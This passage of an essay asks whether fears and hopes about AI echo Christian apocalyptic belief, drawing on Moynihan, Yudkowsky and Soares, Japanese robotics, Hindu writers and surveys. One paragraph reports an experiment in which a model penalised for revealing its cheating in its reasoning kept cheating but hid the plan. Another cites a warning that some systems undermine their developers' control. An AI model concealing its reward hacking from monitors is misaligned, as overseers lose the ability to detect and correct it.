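In the interview with The Nation, O'Gieblyn compares AI optimists and people who fear extinction to two groups of American Christians who disagree about the thousand-year reign in Revelation. She likens the optimists to postmillennialists, who hope to build a better world before Christ returns, as the Social Gospel movement tried to do by helping the poor. She likens those who fear extinction to premillennialists, who taught her at Bible school and expect the world to get worse until God destroys it, with the faithful taken up to heaven in time. She adds that the two AI camps feed off each other and distract everyone from the harm that technology is already doing.

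The historian Thomas Moynihan would object to the second half of that comparison. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), he argues that nobody could think of human extinction in the modern sense until a few centuries ago. In the old stories, the end of the world always has a moral or a revelation, and something of value survives in heaven, in the gods or in a new creation. After extinction in the modern sense, the universe carries on without us and without any purpose.

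In Moynihan's history, the idea has its own, mostly scientific, origins. Ancient philosophers such as Lucretius thought that nature eventually replaced whatever it lost. Even in the eighteenth century, many people who could imagine humanity dying out assumed that it would evolve again. Fossils helped to change their minds. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills humanity while the rest of nature goes on. The AI version came much later, in 2000, when the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine set to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might turn the solar system, people included, into computing equipment.

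This is a good answer to the claim that fear of extinction is simply the Book of Revelation without God. But the history Moynihan traces also has religious sources. Medieval theologians helped develop the idea of a possible world without human minds, though they believed God would never make one. Moynihan also credits Fedorov, who appears in O'Gieblyn's lineage as a Christian, with one of the first calls to protect humanity from extinction by leaving Earth. He calls the discovery of extinction perhaps "one of our crowning achievements", because it showed people how much depended on them. Extinction may be meaningless, but a warning about it can still give the people who hear it the most important part in history. In Blumenberg's terms, extinction may be a new idea that has taken over an old question.

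*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is the obvious book to test these readings on. Its central claim is conditional. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains, they think AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than people at everything, and that life on Earth would end if the companies succeeded.

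This story has no elect. Premillennialists expect God to rescue the faithful, but here the people who heeded the warning die along with the engineers who ignored it. The disaster brings no redemption either, since the machine kills people as a side effect of pursuing goals that have nothing to do with them. Yudkowsky has long believed that a superintelligence with the right goals could do immense good, so his thinking does include a kind of paradise, but the catastrophe doesn't lead to it.

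The book sets no date, but Yudkowsky was less careful when he was younger. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010." People associate failed deadlines like this with doomsday preachers, and this one is a reason to distrust his confidence about timing.

Warnings of AI doom differ most from premillennialism in holding that people can prevent the disaster. O'Gieblyn's teachers thought there was nothing anyone could do, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop work on superintelligence everywhere. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* discusses a similar remedy, delaying superintelligence until someone can guarantee its alignment, meaning that its goals fit human ones.

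Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion, replies in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that religious warnings are usually conditional too, since some people will be spared if they are faithful. He also discusses a comparison between Yudkowsky and the prophet Jonah, whose threats of destruction made people more devout. Johnson worries that frightening stories about AI make it look powerful and so attract more money to it. But in the Bible, the people of Nineveh change their ways after Jonah's warning, and God spares the city. If the book resembles scripture at all, it is closer to this older kind of prophecy, which leaves people a choice, than to Revelation, where the end is already settled.

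Warnings of AI doom keep only two parts of the apocalyptic pattern, an imminent catastrophe and an enemy with nearly unlimited power. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, emphasizes the second, accusing Yudkowsky of confusing a human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity." The superintelligence in these warnings certainly has godlike abilities. Whether that makes it a fantasy depends on whether a machine could really become so powerful, and calling it a deity doesn't help to answer that.

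### Is a religious origin evidence against a prediction?

Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. In 1931, for example, Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom." The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories, partly because they reminded him of Genesis. The resemblance was real, but it was not evidence of whether the universe had a beginning. Most cosmologists accepted the Big Bang after 1965, when astronomers reported the faint radiation it should have left behind.

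The best reply is that origins sometimes tell us how far to trust a person. If someone believes a thing because it is comforting, or out of habit, they would probably believe it whether or not it was true. Bayes's rule makes the point precisely. Let *D* mean that disaster is coming and *W* that somebody warns of it. Hearing the warning multiplies the odds of disaster by

P(*W* | *D*) / P(*W* | not *D*).

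If people warn of AI doom equally often whether or not the danger is real, a warning shouldn't change our opinion. It would count against disaster only if people warned less often when the danger was real. So a religious origin can, at most, give us reason to disregard someone's word. It can't show that the prediction is false, and it doesn't affect any reasons they give, which other people can check for themselves.

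This suspicion applies more strongly to Kurzweil than to Yudkowsky. Kurzweil hopes to live forever and to see his father again, so he has an obvious motive to believe that technology will soon make both possible. Hardly anyone wants the human extinction that Yudkowsky predicts. Still, a prophet of doom may enjoy being important, or feel the "grim satisfaction" in Johnson's title. Johnson borrows the phrase from an Arthur C. Clarke story about a telephone network that becomes conscious and destroys humanity.

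In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy suggests a way to tell serious warnings from enjoyable ones. He accepts that people's fondness for stories of doom is a reason for some extra suspicion, and he applies two tests, which are how good the believers' evidence is and whether they act as though they mean what they say. Climate scientists pass both, because they work to high standards of evidence and some of them have decided not to have children. Levy thinks it is probably too soon to say the same of experts who predict AI doom. The second test helps identify people who are only playing with an idea, but sincere believers can still be wrong, as were the few doomsday cult members who, Levy notes, gave up their jobs and money.

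A related argument is that prophets of doom have always been wrong before. Max TK, who writes on LessWrong, complains that people use it to dismiss concern about AI without looking at the reasons. Past predictions of human extinction were also bound to be wrong, since nobody would be left to count a correct one. Failed predictions do count against the forecasters who set dates for them, but as The Guardian says of Yudkowsky, a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right."

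When Horgan asked Yudkowsky in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* whether he was religious in any way, Yudkowsky said no and added that humanity should treat religion as a plain mistake, say "Oops" and move on. But people can keep the habits of a faith they despise, so his answer doesn't settle whether his warnings follow a religious pattern.

A better reply comes from the rationalist side of *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. It argues that if an intelligence explosion will really happen, the right concepts for describing it won't look much like old religious fears and fantasies, even though people who controlled it could use it to fulfil many old wishes. Those wishes explain a good deal of the resemblance to religion. People have always wanted to escape death, so anyone who imagines an enormously powerful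 technology will think of using it for that, whether or not they have read the Bible. On this argument, readers can judge the concepts by how well they predict.

Geraci describes the religious pattern in AI futurism and leaves open whether the predictions will come true. Some later critics are less cautious. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writes of "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality" in speculation about AI, and repeats the old joke about the singularity as "the rapture of the geeks." Grba also argues that a program built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. This is a real objection, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with religion. The usual answer is that domination wouldn't have to be the program's ultimate purpose, because power is useful for almost any goal.

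The AI company Mechanize objects in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and offer no theory that data could refute. Nobody can safely test their whole forecast, but parts of it are open to evidence. Lawfare identifies three questions their book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

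An experiment that OpenAI researchers published in March 2025 bears on the first question. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plan. The penalty had partly taught it to hide what it was doing, which is the kind of unintended result that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. However, the researchers noticed the hidden cheating, and the model was far too weak to overthrow anyone.

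## Are these visions of AI peculiar to the Western Christian world?

Calling an idea culturally specific can mean that it began in one culture, that mostly people from that culture hold it today, or that it is valid only for them. The first can be true without the other two. Mathematicians in India developed decimal digits, for example, but almost everyone now uses them, and they work equally well for everybody. If visions of AI are "Western," it isn't in the third sense, because an experiment like OpenAI's should come out the same in Beijing as in San Francisco, whatever religion the researchers grew up with.

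A forecast that a machine could escape human control is as valid in one culture as in another, but the appeal of a hope about AI depends on what people want and believe. Buddhism, for example, teaches that there is no permanent self, so a Buddhist might reasonably ask what uploading a mind would preserve.

Geraci says that apocalyptic ideas about AI began in the West and are held by Westerners, though he allows that other cultures may differ among themselves. He uses Japan to argue that a different religious background leads to a different attitude to machines.

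### Robots in Japan

In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and rivers, and in things people make. Geraci thinks this helps the Japanese welcome robots into public life. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some visitors prayed to it. When factories began installing industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies for them and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that "robots have the Buddha-nature within them," meaning the potential to become a buddha.

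Geraci warns against reading too much into Mori's remark. In Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature, and Mori has denied that we can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci also says that research on religion and robotics in Japan needs "considerably more data."

A bigger gap in the argument is that being comfortable around robots is compatible with any view of the singularity. Someone could be fond of a robot dog and still think a superhuman AI might kill everyone, so we can't tell from the Japanese examples whether people in Japan expect an AI apocalypse.

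The Shinto explanation is also disputed. The anthropologist Gygi argues in *Robot Companions* that little is known about early Shinto, and that its image as an ancient, peaceful animism (the belief that spirits inhabit things) owes a lot to a group of Japanese intellectuals writing from the 1970s to the 1990s. Gygi calls the theory that the Japanese are animists about technology "a belief about belief." One much-repeated example is a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery. Two scholars presented it as evidence of a Shinto view of the world, although the magazine article behind the story called it a "Buddhist Monk Machine." The people responsible for the robot told a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary and that the service was free.

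Gygi also argues that the factory ceremonies Geraci cites undermine his case, since Geraci himself wrote in 2006 that factories dropped them once robots became common. A belief that every robot is sacred should have lasted longer. The ceremonies may have been closer to Catholic priests' blessings of fishing boats and cars, which people don't take as evidence that Catholics think cars have souls.

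The philosopher Kureha (呉羽, 2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), separates two attitudes that the animism theory treats as one: seeing a soul in an object and being friendly towards it. People who hit a faulty television are treating it as alive, but not in a friendly way. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire souls sometimes curse people. Kureha finds some evidence that the Japanese differ in the first attitude. In two surveys, Japanese students were more likely to say that objects can have souls than either British and Irish students or American students. The evidence that the Japanese are especially friendly towards objects is much weaker.

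Several studies have measured attitudes to robots. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using questionnaires and an implicit association test. In this test, people use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. If they are slower when robots share a key with pleasant words than when humans do, researchers infer that they associate robots less with pleasant things. Both groups associated pleasant things more with humans and weapons more with robots, even though the Japanese staff reported far more experience with robots.

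*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split when comparing Japanese and Dutch participants. The Japanese gave more positive answers in the questionnaire, but the implicit test showed no difference between the groups. Only 320 of the 669 people recruited completed both parts, and Kureha notes that researchers have questioned the validity of such tests. Still, MacDorman and colleagues' explanation for the split is plausible. They suggest that the Japanese see themselves as a robot-friendly nation and may give the expected answer when they aren't sure what they feel.

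An earlier survey of seven countries found that Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and that the Japanese worried about robots' effects on society. It recruited from groups with special interests, including online robot forums, so its results may reflect the views of enthusiasts more than differences between countries.

The best evidence for Geraci's view is Ikari, Sato and colleagues' *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023), which surveyed 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people on how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot, for instance by shooting at it with a pellet gun. The Japanese objected more, by about half a standard deviation. Objections were stronger among Japanese people who tended to treat objects as alive, and weaker among Americans who placed humans at the centre of the world. Religious belief and attendance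 were also associated with more concern for robots in Japan and less in the US, though they explained less of the variation than these attitudes did. The researchers left out questions closely tied to Shinto, so they found a link with a general habit of mind rather than with Shinto doctrine.

Religion probably has some effect on how people treat robots, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Japanese companies that installed robots usually retrained their workers instead of dismissing them, and workers with lifetime jobs have less reason to fear robots.

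### Other ends of the world

Other religions besides Christianity have stories about the end of the age, so a modern version does not necessarily come from Christianity.

| Tradition | How the present age ends | The dead | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | A false messiah deceives people, Jesus returns and defeats him, and later a trumpet sounds | God raises and judges everyone | Paradise or hell |
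| Hinduism (the Puranas) | Kalki, an incarnation of the god Vishnu, destroys the wicked | Already reborn, many times over | A new golden age, then another decline |
| Buddhism | People gradually lose the Buddha's teaching | Reborn according to their actions | Maitreya, the next Buddha, teaches it again |

The Islamic account is closest to Revelation, since it also has a resurrection and a judgement. But Islam shares much of its ancestry with Judaism and Christianity, so the similarity is more a reason to call these visions of AI "Abrahamic" instead of "Christian" than to give up the religious reading.

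Hindu and Buddhist accounts are a better test, and they match less well. Their ages recur in cycles, so no ending is final, and the next one is usually far off. By the traditional reckoning, the Kali Yuga, the degenerate age we are living in, began in 3102 BCE and lasts 432,000 years, so nearly 427,000 remain. Yet rebels in fourteenth-century China preached that Maitreya was about to arrive, which shows that people can expect an imminent and better world without drawing on the Bible. As in Christianity, the end in these traditions is not extinction in Moynihan's sense.

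Other religions therefore had the materials for an apocalyptic vision of AI, but that doesn't show that anyone used them. In India, the best-studied case, the vision seems to have come from the United States.

### Transhumanism in India

In 2010 Geraci wrote that scholars had "no idea" how India's religious traditions might affect robotics. He later held research posts in Bengaluru, in 2012–13 and 2018–19, and published *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. *Rethinking India's global approach to AI* (Lokmat Times, 2022) summarises the book's argument. An ideology of apocalyptic progress, drawing on both science and science fiction, accompanied AI in the US for decades and then gained a foothold in India. Indian scientists and futurists revised this transhumanist vision and brought traditional Hindu values into it. According to the synopsis at Blackwell's, Geraci concludes that other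 visions should temper the apocalyptic approach to AI.

One of his chapters has "The Iron Horsemen of the Apocalypse" in its title, and another has "Horses, Robots, and the Digital Future of India." Horses appear in both Christian and Hindu apocalyptic traditions. In Revelation, four horsemen bring conquest, war, famine and death, and in Hindu tradition, Kalki comes with a white horse to end the Kali Yuga.

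In the Indian case, the answer depends on what "Western" means. The ideas arrived from America, which supports a Western origin, but the case counts against the view that only people with a Christian background can find them convincing. Many Indian scientists work in English and follow American research, and this may have been enough to make the ideas convincing.

A recent Hindu argument about AI uses none of this end-of-age material. Katir (2026) begins *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists* much as Kurzweil does, listing AI's victories from chess in 1997 to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and concludes that progress is exponential. He thinks machines could eventually do the work of 95 percent of people. Some people would then reject the technology and live simply, most would lose themselves in endless entertainment, and a third group would spend their free time on worship and meditation,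 as only renunciates and the old could previously do at length.

Katir admits that a weapon system or an engineered disease could destroy this future, but calls such a catastrophe "profoundly unlikely" because, he says, the gods guide the world like captains steering a ship past icebergs. He adds that humanity adapted to gunpowder and nuclear weapons, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no one could make the argument if humanity had died out.

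The article differs from the Christian pattern in one respect. Katir says most of his readers will see the world in 50 or even 500 years "thanks to reincarnation." Someone who expects to be reborn doesn't need uploading to see the future, and the traditional goal is to escape the cycle of rebirth. But divine guidance makes a good outcome look almost certain in his argument, as accelerating returns do in Kurzweil's. Katir also leaves out the Kali Yuga, which would fit awkwardly with his optimism. He writes from California, so his article can't show what Hindus in India think either.

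### Warnings from outside the West

Other Hindus are more worried. Pandya (2024), in *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, fears that algorithms written by AI will control everything and that "human beings are slowly becoming irrelevant." Pandya helps lead the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a religious movement that claims 100 million members. In his Hindu view, spiritual growth depends on free will and responsibility for one's actions, so a machine that makes people's decisions for them could keep them from liberation. He fears a gradual loss of control, with no single moment of catastrophe and no extinction.

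Pandya is a religious leader and a former psychiatrist, so his essay doesn't show what non-Western AI researchers think. In July 2025, though, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, signed a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control with Geoffrey Hinton and others at a meeting in Shanghai. The signatories warned that some systems already tended to undermine their developers' attempts to control them.

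Neither warning is fully independent of the West. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk mainly in the US and Europe, published Pandya's essay as part of its work with traditional religions, and Western scientists helped write the Shanghai statement. The warnings are good evidence that people without a Christian background hold these fears, but not that the fears arose independently outside the West. Yao and his colleagues also gave reasons based on how AI systems behave, which could persuade a researcher of any religion.

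### What Americans expect

Surveys can show how common apocalyptic expectations are, which individual writers can't. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans or a divine power will cause it, how much control they feel they have, and whether they think it will be good or bad. The researchers developed it through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the US and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. They chose the American sample to include Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the figure for the whole country may differ.

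Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk, assigned at random. They rated how severe it was and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk and were more willing to act, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support prevention.

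This fits the earlier contrast between Yudkowsky and the premillennialists. It also suggests that "apocalyptic" is too broad a label to predict what anyone will do. However, people who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, a result the researchers call puzzling.

The differences between religions are more relevant here. Evangelicals and Muslims both scored highly on belief that the end would have a divine cause and tended to see it as a step towards something better, while nonreligious people did neither. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* also reports that belief in the end generally declined with age, except in these two groups. If nonreligious Americans had simply removed God from the Christian story, one might expect them to still believe in its happy ending. Most don't seem to, though transhumanists, a small minority,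 might.

The study is correlational, so it can't show that beliefs about the end cause people's responses to risk. A general distrust of institutions, for example, could affect both. Only about a fifth of the main sample would have considered technological risks. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that the researchers didn't test the link with risk in Canada, and nobody in the study lived outside North America. Petrova mentions that future work could include societies that see time as cyclical, which is the comparison a claim about the Christian West most needs.

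### The problem of Latin America

Surveys of attitudes to AI cover much of the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports on 32 countries and finds that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, often in the same people. On average, people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited about products and services that use AI, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous.

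Countries' attitudes to AI do not simply depend on whether they are mostly Christian. Most Latin Americans are Christians, and evangelical churches have grown quickly there, but the region's attitudes are closer to Asia's. Southeast Asian countries also differ in religion, with Indonesia mostly Muslim and Thailand mostly Buddhist, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes them as consistently the most optimistic.

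Christian eschatology contains both hope and fear, so a defender of the religious reading could argue that Latin America inherited the hope and Europe the fear. That argument would let the reading fit any result, unless its defenders could predict which Christians will be hopeful and explain why.

Economic expectations seem a better guide to these attitudes. The previous year's survey, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, found that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks." People who expect AI to bring growth have an ordinary reason to look forward to it, while people in richer countries may feel they have more to lose. Stanford HAI also finds that Southeast Asians have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, which could make them less nervous.

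These surveys don't directly test the religious reading, since someone can be excited about an AI product without expecting to live forever, or nervous about losing a job without fearing extinction. The wording of the questions also affects the results. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more people concerned than excited about AI's use, while Ipsos found the two feelings about equally common. Ipsos also surveys people online, and in many poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population.

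### A comparison that could settle it

*Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* (2023) offers three explanations for the differences between Asians and Westerners: history, religion and exposure to the technology. Countries differ in all of these at once, so comparing Japan with America can't separate their effects. It would be better to compare individuals and ask about the beliefs themselves: whether they expect machines to end the present order within their lifetime, whether they expect to escape death by uploading their minds, and whether they think AI might kill everyone.

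Suppose *B* measures how strongly someone holds one of these beliefs. A simple model would be

*B* = *a* + *rR* + *wW* + *mM*,

where *R* is 1 for people raised as Christians and 0 for everyone else, *W* is wealth, and *M* is exposure to American films, books and technology news. The number *r* is then the difference that a Christian upbringing makes between people who are equally rich and have seen the same films. If heritage matters in its own right, *r* should be above zero, including among people who have since left the church, because the secularization thesis is about them in particular.

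American media might contain Christian stories, though. A Buddhist in Bangkok could get the plot of Revelation from *The Terminator* without reading the Bible. Then *m* would be large and *r* small, but the ideas would still be partly Christian in origin, even though believing them didn't require a Christian upbringing.

South Korea would be a good place to start testing this, because Protestants, Catholics, Buddhists and nonreligious people live in the same cities and watch much the same films. The Indian state of Kerala would be even better for separating "Christian" from "Western," since it had Christian communities many centuries before European missionaries arrived. If Christianity matters more, Kerala's Christians should expect an AI apocalypse more often than Hindu neighbours with similar incomes and viewing habits. If American media matter more, people in both communities who follow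 Silicon Valley should expect one more often than those who don't.
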